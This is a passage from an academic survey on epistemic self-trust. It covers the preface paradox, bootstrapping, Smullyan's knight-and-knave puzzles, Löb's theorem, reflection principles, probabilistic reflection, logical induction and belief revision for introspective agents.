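Giving up conjunction doesn't make the author of the 299-claim book consistent, since her beliefs still cannot all be true. Foley thinks such inconsistency can be rational, and Clarke retells his example. Nine of the ten cups on a table cover a pea. A player must say whether each cup covers one, and she wins a dollar for each correct answer and loses a dollar for each mistake. If she says "pea" every time, she is certain to make one mistake, and she wins eight dollars. If she tries to avoid that mistake by picking one cup as the empty one, she has a one in ten chance of winning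 ten dollars and otherwise wins six. That averages $6.40, so she does better on average by accepting the certain mistake.

This reply depends on the previous one, because an agent whose beliefs were inconsistent and fully closed under logical consequence would believe everything. Foley's analogy also applies only to the aim of having many true beliefs and few false ones, so Clarke's worry about valid arguments needs a separate answer.

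Makinson suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since the author would have to change some of her beliefs to make the set rational, and he did not say which ones.

#### Denying the modest belief

An author who wants to keep both closure and consistency could refuse to write the disclaimer. Makinson thought it would be rash for a philosopher to declare all his present views correct, and the arithmetic supports this judgment unless the philosopher is extraordinarily confident in each view.

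A subtler option is to keep the disclaimer but deny that it contradicts the book. According to Clarke, Simon Evnine and Sherrilyn Roush both take the disclaimer to be a belief about the author's beliefs, whereas most of the book is about something else. The author may not have an accurate list of what she believes. Evnine suggests that she might vaguely suppose that she has some further belief, and that it is the false one. In the possible-worlds models, a consistent but modest agent must be ignorant about herself in this way. Clarke objects that some authors do have an accurate list of the claims in their books. If such an author believes each item on the list and also believes that one of them is false, her beliefs are still inconsistent.

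Clarke's own defence of the author relies on a change of context. He imagines that Jennifer, a historian, has just lectured on her book when a Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance for in effect claiming to have made no errors. She replies that she never addressed that question, that she is sure she has made some errors, and that she is not retracting anything. The reply seems fair, and Clarke thinks this is because the possibilities she means to exclude in the body of the book differ from those that matter in the preface. In a chapter on a battle, for example, she might mean to exclude rival accounts of who won, but not the possibility that she copied a date wrongly, which is the kind of error she has in mind in the preface. This defence runs into difficulty when Jennifer considers all the book's claims together with her admission of error. If her beliefs in that context are consistent,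 she must have dropped either the admission or one of the claims, but she told Professor Socrates that she was dropping neither.

### Checking one's faculties by using them

The author's credence of 0.99 in each of her claims must be reasonable for her to have good reason to believe that most of them are true. Whether it is reasonable depends on how reliable her eyesight, memory and reasoning are, which raises the question of whether she can check this.

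*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) considers sense perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am relying on perception. I could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. Even a science of ecology advanced enough to work out where goldfinches must be would rest on observations. Pointing out that perception lets people make successful predictions doesn't help either, because somebody has to observe that the predictions came true.

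A simple check of whether perception is reliable would list many entries such as "at noon she formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch, and there was a goldfinch". If 97 per cent of the listed beliefs were true, one could conclude that perception is reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises, so the argument is not circular in the way that "*p*, therefore *p*" is. But Alston calls it epistemically circular, because nobody could accept the premises without already relying on perception in practice.

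He thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He suggests that someone who looks out of the window and seems to see a tree is justified in believing there is a tree, as long as she has no reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first need a justified belief that perception is reliable. The argument's premises can therefore be justified before she has any view about reliability, and can then support the belief that perception is reliable.

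Some philosophers, such as Laurence BonJour, hold that seeming to see a tree does not justify believing there is one unless one already has a justified belief that such experiences are a good guide. Alston replies that this requirement leads to a regress. If the experience is not enough without that belief, then the experience and the belief together should not be enough without a further justified belief that the combination is a good guide, and so on. The regress has to stop somewhere, and Alston sees no reason not to stop it at the beginning, by accepting that the experience is enough.

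He does find two limits to the argument. It cannot persuade anybody who really doubts perception, because that person would not accept the premises. It also cannot satisfy somebody who insists on showing that every belief she uses is justified. She can defend her belief about the tree by citing the principle that perceptual experience justifies belief, but if she is then asked why she accepts that principle, she has to say that perception is reliable, which is what she set out to show. This second limit depends on Alston's view that an experience can justify a belief only if it is a reliable guide, and he grants that the view is controversial.

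### A flawless record at no cost

Alston's defence seems to make it too easy to confirm that one is reliable. Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with an example that *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) retells. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge is right. The next day it reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it is right again. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

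Stewart Cohen's version concerns a faculty rather than an instrument. As *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes it, someone looks at a series of coloured cards. The first card looks red, so she believes it is red and notes that it is the colour it looks. After doing the same with the rest, she concludes that her colour vision is reliable. This kind of reasoning is called bootstrapping.

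Any agent with positive introspection can do the same with all its beliefs. The author believes *s*₁ and believes that she believes it, so by closure she believes that she is right about *s*₁. She can repeat this for every claim in the book and give herself 100 out of 100 without checking any sources, and she would get the same score if half the book were wrong.

Where does Roxanne go wrong? Barnett breaks her reasoning into four steps:

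1. She has good reason to believe that the tank is full on the first day.
2. She therefore has good reason to believe that the gauge was right that day, and likewise on the other days.
3. She therefore has good reason to believe that it made no errors in ten days.
4. She therefore has good reason to believe that it is reliable.

One could reject step 2 even though it is a simple deduction. If a wall is red, it is not a white wall under red light, but someone who has only looked at the wall cannot use this deduction to rule out the red light. Barnett answers that even if Roxanne cannot get her reason from the deduction, it would be very odd for her to believe that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full" but have no opinion about whether the gauge is right.

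Small risks of error accumulate, as in the preface paradox, but over ten days they accumulate too little to justify rejecting step 3. If a reliable gauge has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right each day, the chance of ten correct readings is still 99 per cent.

That leaves the generalisation in step 4. Titelbaum shows that Roxanne does not need it if she knows that the gauge is either reliable or never right. A single "correct" reading would then prove that it is reliable.

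Barnett therefore rejects step 1, arguing that Roxanne shouldn't have believed the gauge because she had no prior reason to think it reliable. Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists have to accept step 1 because the gauge is in fact reliable. According to *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity* (2013), some of them defend reliabilism by arguing that circular reasoning is less objectionable than it seems. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on bootstrapping, short of a ban, are enough to block the objection.

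Barnett's diagnosis fits fuel gauges well, but applying it to one's own mind is risky. If nobody may rely on perception, memory or reasoning without a prior reason to think them reliable, it is hard to see where that reason could come from. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought using reason to defend reason was as ridiculous as asking a man whose honesty is in question whether he is honest.

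A person's claim to be reliable can sometimes be evidence that he is. Barnett imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If he says that another islander is a knight, and she had no idea whether that one was a knight or a fool, her credence that he is right should be 3/4. If he says that he himself is a knight, her credence that he is one should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because a fool might have said "no". But if he could also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly, and all three are equally likely, his claim no longer helps. A knave would also claim to be a knight, so her credence should then be 0.4 that he is a knight, 0.2 that he is a fool and 0.4 that he is a knave. On average, she should still expect him to be right half the time, as she did before he spoke. Barnett thinks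 this is why Descartes could not use reason to dispel the suspicion that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him.

Barnett tries to escape the problem by rejecting Reid's comparison. People may need a reason before they rely on gauges or strangers, but not before they rely on their own faculties. If this is right, he says, using those faculties to verify their own reliability should pose no further problem. This may not help with Cohen's cards. Barnett himself observes that a procedure bound to produce a favourable result seems pointless, and looking at the cards is bound to produce one whether or not the viewer is entitled to trust her eyes. She would learn more by comparing her judgements of colour with the labels on the backs of the cards. She would still be using her eyes, so Alston's circularity would remain, but she could find out that she had been wrong.

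### Trust without proof

In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, Foley accepts that nobody can show that her faculties are reliable without relying on them, and concludes that all inquiry involves some faith in oneself. He does not think this makes inquiry irrational. On his account, a person's opinions are rational if they would stand up to her own most searching criticism, by her own deepest standards. She needs no proof to start trusting herself, but she can lose the right to that trust, for example by learning that people in her position usually get such questions wrong.

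One objection is that a crank's opinions might survive his own most searching criticism because his standards are as strange as his opinions. Foley accepts this, since he does not think rationality guarantees truth, or even reliability. But then the crank's self-trust is as legitimate as anyone else's, so legitimate self-trust does not assure people that they are not cranks themselves.

Another objection is that Foley gives each person's own opinions a special status. He partly answers it by arguing that trusting myself commits me to some trust in other people, since their faculties are much like mine and I got many of my opinions and ways of thinking from them. But when we disagree, he allows my opinion to cancel the presumption in favour of yours, unless I have a particular reason to think you are better placed to judge. This is hard to reconcile with impartiality between my beliefs and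 other people's.

In *Self-Trust* (1997), Keith Lehrer tries to explain more fully why trusting oneself is reasonable. His account concerns what a person accepts, meaning what she endorses on reflection in order to get at the truth, rather than every belief she happens to have. If she accepts that she is trustworthy in what she accepts, this gives her a reason to accept each thing she does, including her own trustworthiness. Lehrer compares the principle that she is trustworthy to the keystone of an arch, which holds up the other stones and is held up by them.

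The obvious objection is that an untrustworthy person who accepts that she is trustworthy can reason in exactly the same way. Lehrer replies that her reasoning would then depend on a false premise and could not give her knowledge. This distinguishes her from a trustworthy person, but it doesn't help either of them find out which one she is. The reasoning has the same weakness as Roxanne's, since it cannot lead the person who uses it to conclude that she is untrustworthy.

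Lehrer nevertheless defends a more modest trust than the possible-worlds models, which require trust in all one's beliefs. Somebody can be trustworthy in what she accepts and still make mistakes, as an honest and careful witness can. Lehrer's reasoner could accept every claim in her book, accept that she is trustworthy, and still write the disclaimer in the preface.

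## Agents that can reason about sentences referring to their own beliefs

In the preface paradox, a writer doubts that all her beliefs are true because she knows she has been wrong before. Agents that can reason about sentences whose truth depends on whether they believe them have another reason for doubt. Full self-trust leads these agents into error or contradiction, however good their evidence is. Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987) introduces self-referential sentences of this kind with a story about an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones.

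A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let *k* be "the native is a knight", and let B cover everything the visitor ever comes to believe. The native is a knight exactly if his statement is true, so

*k* ↔ ¬B*k*.

Suppose that the visitor accepts the rules of the island, that her beliefs satisfy closure, and that she is conceited, Smullyan's word for an agent with self-trust. She reasons as follows:

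1. If I believe *k*, then *k* is false, because he said I would never believe it.
2. If I believe *k*, then *k* is true, because my beliefs are always true.
3. So I do not believe *k*.
4. That is what he said, so *k* is true.

She now believes *k* and also believes that she does not believe it. The second belief is false. If the rules of the island really hold, the first is false too, because the native wrongly predicted that she would never believe he is a knight, which makes him a knave.

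Her trust in her own accuracy causes the error. Another visitor who is always accurate, but has no opinion about whether she is, cannot take step 2, so the argument gives her no reason to believe *k*. An onlooker who knows that she is accurate can work out that the native must be a knight, because if he were a knave, she would falsely believe him to be a knight. The visitor herself would make an error if she relied on the same fact.

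The conceited visitor has the Moorean belief "*k*, but I do not believe *k*". She is not yet inconsistent, but she would be if she also had positive introspection.

A reasoner can become inconsistent even if she believes only that she is consistent, and not that she is always right. Smullyan ranks reasoners by how much they believe about their own reasoning. A reasoner of type 1 has closure, and one of type 2 also believes that she has it. Type 3 adds positive introspection, and type 4 adds the belief that one has it. Suppose a type 4 visitor believes that she is consistent. She reasons that if she came to believe *k*, she would believe the native's statement that she does not believe *k*. She would also believe that she does believe *k*, so she would be inconsistent. Since she believes she is consistent, she concludes that she will never believe *k*. But that is what the native said, so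 she comes to believe *k* and becomes inconsistent.

This is a version of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If B*p* means "*p* is provable in this mathematical system" instead of "the visitor believes *p*", the same argument shows that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The visitor can avoid the problem by refusing to believe the rules of the island, but an agent cannot do this if it believes ordinary arithmetic and its language has a predicate for its own beliefs. Gödel showed how to assign numbers to sentences, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. For any property of sentences that the language can express, one can then construct a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If the property is "the agent does not believe it", this gives a sentence *k*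 for which *k* ↔ ¬B*k* follows from arithmetic, so by closure the agent must believe the equivalence.

The possible-worlds models of belief avoided this problem because they contain no such sentence. In the traveller's table, she considers *w*₂ and *w*₃ possible and has the same beliefs in both. If *k* ↔ ¬B*k* held in both worlds, *k* would therefore have the same truth value in both. If *k* were true in both, she would believe it, which would make it false. If *k* were false in both, she would not believe it, which would make it true.

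### Löb's theorem for belief

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that trust in a single belief can be enough to produce that belief. In Smullyan's version, a patient of type 4 is considering a visit to the island's mineral baths. Her doctor tells her the cure is largely psychological and will work if she believes it will. She trusts him, so she believes B*p* → *p*, where *p* is "the cure will work". She has a specific reason to think this belief would make itself true, so she isn't being conceited. But she has no evidence that she will ever have the belief.

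On the island, a native tells the patient, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work." Let *s* be "this native is a knight". Each line of the table is something she comes to believe.

| | She believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B*p* → *p* | Her doctor told her |
| 2 | *s* ↔ (B*s* → *p*) | The native's statement and the rules of the island |
| 3 | B*s* → B(B*s* → *p*) | If she believes he is a knight, she will believe what he said |
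| 4 | B*s* → BB*s* | She believes that she has positive introspection |
| 5 | B*s* → B*p* | From 3 and 4, since she believes that her beliefs satisfy closure |
| 6 | B*s* → *p* | From 5 and 1 |
| 7 | *s* | From 6 and 2, since line 6 is what the native said |
| 8 | B*s* | From 7, by positive introspection |
| 9 | *p* | From 6 and 8 |

To reach line 3, she starts from her belief in line 2 that *s* → (B*s* → *p*). By positive introspection, she believes that she believes this, and she also believes that her beliefs satisfy closure. She can therefore conclude that if she ever believes *s*, she will believe B*s* → *p*.

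The patient ends up expecting the cure to work, and if the doctor was right, it will. Her reasoning was not about the baths, and the native may even have been lying about them, because the argument depends only on her belief in the island's rules.

The same proof works for any *p* if the agent's language contains a sentence *s* that the agent believes to be equivalent to B*s* → *p*. Such an agent believes "if I believe *p*, then *p*" only if it believes *p*. Closure guarantees the converse, so the agent trusts itself about exactly the sentences it believes. Smullyan calls such an agent modest.

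Löb's theorem also answers the logician Leon Henkin's question about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Suppose a native tells the visitor, "You will believe that I am a knight." She then believes *k* ↔ B*k*, and therefore B*k* → *k*. If her language also contains the sentence *s* that Löb's proof needs, she comes to believe *k*, so the native is right.

General self-trust has much worse consequences, because an agent that trusts itself about every *p* comes to believe every *p*, including contradictions. Even without general self-trust, an agent can become inconsistent by believing that it has no opinion about something. Suppose the traveller belongs to type 4, has these sentences in her language, and believes that she does not believe the café is open. By closure, she also believes "if I believe that it is open, then it is open", so by Löb's theorem she comes to believe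 that it is open. By positive introspection, she then believes that she believes it is open, which contradicts her belief that she does not.

KD45, the standard logic of belief, therefore becomes inconsistent if one adds such a sentence for every *p*. Closure and negative introspection give the agent self-trust, so it believes everything, but under the consistency law, ¬B⊥, it cannot believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the problem arises even without negative introspection. The consistency law is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, which is self-trust about a contradiction. An agent in KD45 believes every law of the logic, so it believes this one, and by Löb's theorem it then believes ⊥.

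The same difficulty arises in logics of knowledge. They usually have K*p* → *p* as a law, and their agents know all the laws. If these agents also have positive introspection and the corresponding sentences about knowledge, they know everything.

### Doing without the sentences

Logicians usually avoid the problem by treating belief as an operator on sentences rather than a predicate that applies to names of sentences. Kurt Konolige's *Ideal Introspective Belief* (1992) recommends an operator partly because a predicate can lead to inconsistency. But Perlis's *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (1986) points out that operators are no safer than predicates once the language allows self-reference. KD45 is consistent because its language is limited, and writing B as an operator is one way to keep it limited.

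An agent with such a limited language loses the ability to talk freely about particular sentences. Suppose the traveller finds a noticeboard that reads "You do not believe the sentence on this noticeboard." She can wonder whether the sentence is true, but an agent with the limited language cannot formulate the question. That agent can still represent to itself that it has a false belief. Perlis (1988) argues in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that an intelligent reasoner needs self-reference to do this, but a quantifier over propositions is enough to express "there is a *p* such that I believe *p*, and *p* is false", as in the author's preface.

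Ahrenbach makes a similar point, arguing that people can reason about self-referential sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. Another of Ahrenbach's arguments is less convincing. Game theorists already use a kind of self-reference when they define common knowledge of *p* as a situation *c* in which *p* is true and everybody knows *c*. But this kind is harmless. The corresponding sentence for the traveller, with *n* for "the train leaves at nine", is

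*c* ↔ (*n* and B*c*).

Her table can represent this sentence, because *c* can be true in *w*₂ and *w*₃ and false in *w*₁, but it cannot represent a sentence that is true exactly when she does not believe it. A logician can therefore accept common knowledge without accepting the sentences in Löb's proof.

Even in a limited language, trusting a single belief can let an agent draw a conclusion he otherwise could not. Konolige imagines an agent who believes that the office copier is broken and that, if he does not believe the repairman has arrived, the copier is fine. It follows that he believes the repairman has arrived. But nothing he has been told implies that the repairman *has* arrived, so he credits himself with a belief he has no way to reach. If he adds the premise "if I believe he has arrived, then he has", he can conclude that the repairman is there.

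Konolige regards this premise as an assumption about how the agent's beliefs relate to the world, not as a general principle of introspection. A fully introspective agent ends up believing the conditional even without this premise, but the premise lets him use the conditional to reach the belief. He then infers a fact about the repairman from a fact about himself, which seems a poor basis for believing that the repairman is in the building.

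### Weakening introspection

Ahrenbach instead keeps self-referential sentences and gives up both positive and negative introspection. Two logics result. Both retain closure and consistency for belief, and in both, knowledge implies truth and belief. The stronger logic adds the principle

B*p* → ¬B¬K*p*,

so that an agent who believes *p* does not believe that she fails to know it. The weaker logic requires only that she does not *know* that she fails to know it. Both principles are more cautious than Stalnaker's, on which whoever believes *p* believes that she knows it. Stalnaker's principle would bring positive introspection back, since an agent that believes it knows *p* also believes that it believes *p*.

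Without positive introspection, lines 4 and 8 of Löb's proof fail. Ahrenbach calls the resulting logics "Löb-safe" and supports the label with a model in which an agent believes B*p* → *p* but does not believe *p*. The model gives less support than it seems to, because it satisfies all of KD45, including positive introspection. Its agent considers only one world possible, and in that world would again consider only that world possible. The traveller's table would have worked equally well, since she trusts herself about the café without believing that it is open. Neither model contains the self-referential sentences that cause the problem.

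These logics are also inconsistent when they include such sentences about knowledge. Let *d* be a sentence for which *d* ↔ ¬K*d* is a law.

1. If the agent knows *d*, then *d* is true, so the agent does not know *d*. Therefore the agent does not know *d*.
2. Since *d* is equivalent to "the agent does not know *d*", it follows that *d* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used only laws of the logic, and the agent knows whatever follows from the laws. So the agent knows *d*, which contradicts step 1.

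The logician Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963, and it uses neither introspection principle. A consistent logic of this kind would also have to weaken the law that knowledge implies truth, or deny that agents know all the laws.

Belief fares better, because beliefs can be false. A theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987 implies that an agent can combine closure, consistency and belief in all the laws with self-referential sentences about belief. But such an agent cannot also have self-trust as a law. The conceited visitor's four steps used no introspection, so if self-trust were a law, they would show from the laws alone that the agent believes *k*, and therefore that *k* is false. Since the agent believes whatever follows from the laws, it would believe both that *k* is true and that it is false. Weakening introspection can therefore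 keep the agent consistent only if self-trust is not a law.

One could instead keep positive introspection and accept Löb's theorem. Logicians do this when they study provability, where B⊥ → ⊥ is not a law. Ahrenbach mentions work on computer programs that read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate can use Löb's theorem to cooperate with a copy of itself. The program resembles the patient, who needed only the right kind of conditional to reach the conclusion. For belief, however, this approach gives up the law that the agent is consistent, and Ahrenbach objects that the logic would then describe how agents think, but not how to think correctly.

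### Trusting a weaker system

The mathematician André Weil joked that God exists because arithmetic is consistent, and the Devil exists because we cannot prove it. Smullyan replies that we can prove arithmetic consistent, though not within arithmetic itself. He also warns, much as Reid did about reason, against wanting a system to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

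A stronger system can, however, express trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T₁ has the same axioms plus, for every sentence *p* of arithmetic,

if T₀ proves *p*, then *p*.

Logicians call this a reflection principle for T₀. T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, because T₁ proves that 0 is not 1 and therefore that T₀ does not prove 0 = 1. T₂ adds a reflection principle for T₁, and so on. Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied sequences of such theories that continue beyond the finite levels. The first level beyond them, T_ω, combines all the finite levels, and the next adds a reflection principle for T_ω.

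Löb's proof fails here because the agent's level 1 beliefs are not the beliefs it trusts at level 1. At level 1, line 5 would give "if I believe *s* at level 1, then I believe *p* at level 1". To reach *p*, the agent would need to trust its level 1 beliefs, but at level 1 it trusts only its level 0 beliefs.

The traveller could trust herself in the same way. She could start with her beliefs about trains and cafés and add the belief that all of those are true. She could then add trust in the enlarged collection, and so on, but the beliefs that express her latest trust would always be outside the collection she trusts. The same limit applies to T_ω, which includes separate statements of trust in each finite level but, if it is consistent, cannot prove the general principle that whatever T_ω proves is true.

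Feferman proved that with a somewhat stronger reflection principle, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some level of a suitable tower. This doesn't provide a method for discovering those truths, because beyond the finite levels there are many ways to describe the axioms of the next system, and choosing a description that leads to the desired theorem can take as much knowledge as the theorem itself. If the trust in T₀ is misplaced, so is the trust in every later level.

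### Approximate trust in one's own probabilities

An agent might avoid the problem by being merely confident in its beliefs. The informal post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raises this possibility for an artificial agent that can modify itself. The agent is deciding whether to save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a program that guesses. The agent would like the engine to establish "if the engine concludes that box A is better than box B, then box A is better." By Löb's theorem, the engine would then conclude that box A is better, whatever is in the boxes.

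One reader replied that the agent needs no such principle, because it can use its engine to predict that guessing would lead to worse results. This reply is like Alston's point that people rely on perception in practice before they have a view about its reliability. The reply leaves open whether the agent can also *believe* its reasoning is trustworthy.

The post proposes calibration as a form of that belief. For every probability *x*, the agent's probability for "I give A probability *x*, and A is true" should be *x* times its probability for "I give A probability *x*". When *x* = 1, the agent is certain that if it is certain of A, then A is true. This seems to lead back to Löb's theorem. The post raises the question of whether allowing an error of 0.01 in *x*, or never being certain of anything, would avoid the problem.

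#### Probabilistic reflection

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved a precise result about an agent's opinions of its own probabilities in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Take any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic, and add to its language a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. Then there is a coherent assignment ℙ of probabilities to all sentences of the enlarged language, including those that contain P, such that the axioms of the theory have probability 1 and, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

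if *a* < ℙ(φ) < *b*, then ℙ(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

Here ℙ gives the agent's actual probabilities, and P is the symbol for those probabilities in the sentences the agent reasons about. If the agent assigns φ probability 0.7, it is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on.

For example, let *h* be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for *h* is below 0.5". If ℙ(*h*) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that its probability for *h* was below 0.5, and therefore certain of *h*, so ℙ(*h*) would be 1. If ℙ(*h*) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that *h* was false, so ℙ(*h*) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The agent is then certain that its probability for *h* is within any positive distance of 0.5, however small, but it gives only probability 0.5 to its being *below* 0.5. The theorem permits this because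 it requires certainty only about intervals that contain the actual value strictly inside them.

Now let *g* be equivalent to "my probability for *g* is below 1". If ℙ(*g*) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of *g*. So ℙ(*g*) is 1, and the agent, like the conceited visitor, is certain both of *g* and that it is not certain of *g*. If belief means certainty, the agent satisfies the self-trust principle for every sentence, because whenever it is not certain of a sentence, it is certain that it isn't. Löb's theorem does not make the agent certain of every sentence, because positive introspection fails. The agent is certain of *g*, and certain that its probability for *g* exceeds every number below 1, but it is also wrongly certain that this probability is below 1.

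The theorem gives the agent nearly perfect knowledge of its own probabilities, but this is no reason to think that those probabilities are accurate. An agent that gives probability 0.99 to its train leaving at 9:00 can satisfy the principle even if the train leaves at 8:40. Trust can also fail at exact thresholds. Conditional on its probability for *h* being at least 0.5, the agent gives *h* probability 0. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable assignment exists. No algorithm can compute one, because such an algorithm would separate the sentences that the theory proves from those it refutes, which is impossible for a theory with enough arithmetic.

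#### The self-trust theorem for logical inductors

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from computability. A coherent agent that is certain of basic arithmetic must also be certain whether the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, since arithmetic settles the question. Garrabrant and colleagues want an agent that can start by giving this claim a probability of about 0.1 and improve that estimate by thinking.

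Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities on each day as market prices. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.1 means that the agent will buy or sell a share for ten cents. A theorem prover steadily adds to a list of proved sentences. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. Its prices need not be coherent on any given day, but they become coherent in the limit.

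Their longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), contains the self-trust theorem. For each day *n*, choose a sentence φₙ, a later day *f*(*n*), a threshold *p*ₙ and a small positive number δₙ. Let *I*ₙ record whether the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*) is above the threshold. It is 0 if the price is at most *p*ₙ, 1 if the price is at least *p*ₙ + δₙ, and rises in a straight line between them. Then

𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) · *I*ₙ) ≳ₙ *p*ₙ · 𝔼ₙ(*I*ₙ).

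Here 𝔼ₙ is the market's expectation on day *n*, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ₙ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows. An efficient algorithm must generate the sentences and the numbers δₙ, and the thresholds must be efficiently computable, continuous functions of the market's prices. The day *f*(*n*) must be computable in time polynomial in *f*(*n*).

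Suppose φₙ is the claim that a particular digit of π is 7, and that the digit will take until day *f*(*n*) to compute. On day *n*, the market's price for φₙ is 0.1, and its expectation that the later price will be clearly above 0.9 is also 0.1. For large *n*, the theorem requires an expectation of at least about 0.09 that the later price will be that high *and* the digit will be 7. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives a probability of at least about 90 per cent that the digit is 7, given that the later price will be clearly above 0.9.

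The threshold is gradual because of self-reference. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*) is at most 0.5". Whenever the later price is above 0.5, the sentence is false. If *I*ₙ jumped straight from 0 to 1 at the threshold, the market would have to give φₙ probability 0.5 on the supposition that the later price is above 0.5, which makes φₙ false. The later price approaches 0.5, because traders could profit if it stayed clearly above or below. If the price is 0.501 and δₙ is 0.1, *I*ₙ is only 0.01, so tiny differences that the market cannot predict have little effect.

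The theorem doesn't limit how inaccurate the market's estimates of its later prices can be on any given day, even after a billion days. It also imposes no constraint if the market's expectation of *I*ₙ shrinks to zero, because both sides then shrink to zero too. It concerns trust in later prices, so it is closer to van Fraassen's Reflection than to the principle that one's present beliefs are true.

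The market also never becomes certain that its theorem prover is trustworthy. Suppose the prover uses a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that does not prove some sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, the theory does not prove "if the theory proves φ, then φ" either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 1, so the market remains at least slightly unsure of this conditional however long it runs.

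## Revising beliefs about one's own beliefs

The traveller trusts her own beliefs, but she is wrong about her train. If somebody tells her so, or tells her anything else about what she believes, she has to revise her beliefs, and she may stop trusting them. On the standard theory of belief revision, if an agent's self-trust survives every revision, then either there are truths the agent cannot consistently accept or it has no false beliefs.

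### Three postulates

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. It represents an agent by the set of sentences the agent believes, closed under logical consequence, and has postulates for how this set changes when the agent learns a sentence *p*. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets 2015) lists eight postulates, three of which matter here.

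- Success: after revising by *p*, the agent believes *p*.
- Preservation: if *p* is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.
- Consistency: if *p* is not itself a contradiction, the revised beliefs are consistent.

Preservation reflects a policy of not giving up beliefs unnecessarily. Someone who believes that the bakery shuts at six and then hears that it is raining has no reason to reconsider her belief about the bakery. If the news contradicts her beliefs, she has to give up at least one of them, and AGM limits her options but does not fully determine which beliefs she gives up.

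The logician Krister Segerberg put the theory into a formal language, dynamic doxastic logic, which has an operator [∗*p*] for "after the agent revises its beliefs by *p*". Success is then [∗*p*]B*p*, and Preservation is

¬B¬*p* → (B*q* → [∗*p*]B*q*).

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed the AGM theory of belief revision with beliefs about the world outside the agent in mind. Learning that it is raining leaves the weather unchanged but changes what the agent believes. If the agent also has beliefs about its own beliefs, the news therefore changes part of what those beliefs are about.

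### Rain in Lund

In *DDL Unlimited*, Lindström and Rabinowicz use an ordinary case to show how this causes trouble. Let *r* be "it is raining in Lund", and suppose the traveller has no opinion about whether *r* is true and knows that she has none. So she believes neither *r* nor ¬*r*, and she believes that she does not believe *r*. Then somebody tells her, correctly, that it is raining there.

1. Since *r* is compatible with her beliefs, Preservation requires her to keep them all, including her belief that she does not believe *r*. So [∗*r*]B¬B*r*.
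2. By Success, [∗*r*]B*r*.
3. She therefore ends up believing *r* and believing that she does not believe it.

A true report that it is raining has led her to the Moorean belief "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is", whose second half is false.

If she also has positive introspection, holding a Moorean belief makes her beliefs inconsistent. Learning something true has then led her to inconsistent beliefs, which violates Consistency.

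In *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, Lindström and Rabinowicz derive the same contradiction from a principle weaker than positive introspection: if a consistent agent believes that it lacks a belief, then it does lack that belief. Rieger adopted this principle to explain Moore's paradox.

The traveller's original table shows where the false belief comes from. She considered two worlds possible: *w*₂, where the station café is open, and *w*₃, where it is closed. Suppose somebody tells her that it is open. This is compatible with her beliefs, so on the AGM account she rules out *w*₃, leaving only *w*₂. But the row for *w*₂ still lists both worlds, so in *w*₂ she has no opinion about the café. She now believes that the café is open and that she has no opinion about it, because she treats a row that describes her beliefs before the news as a description of her beliefs now.

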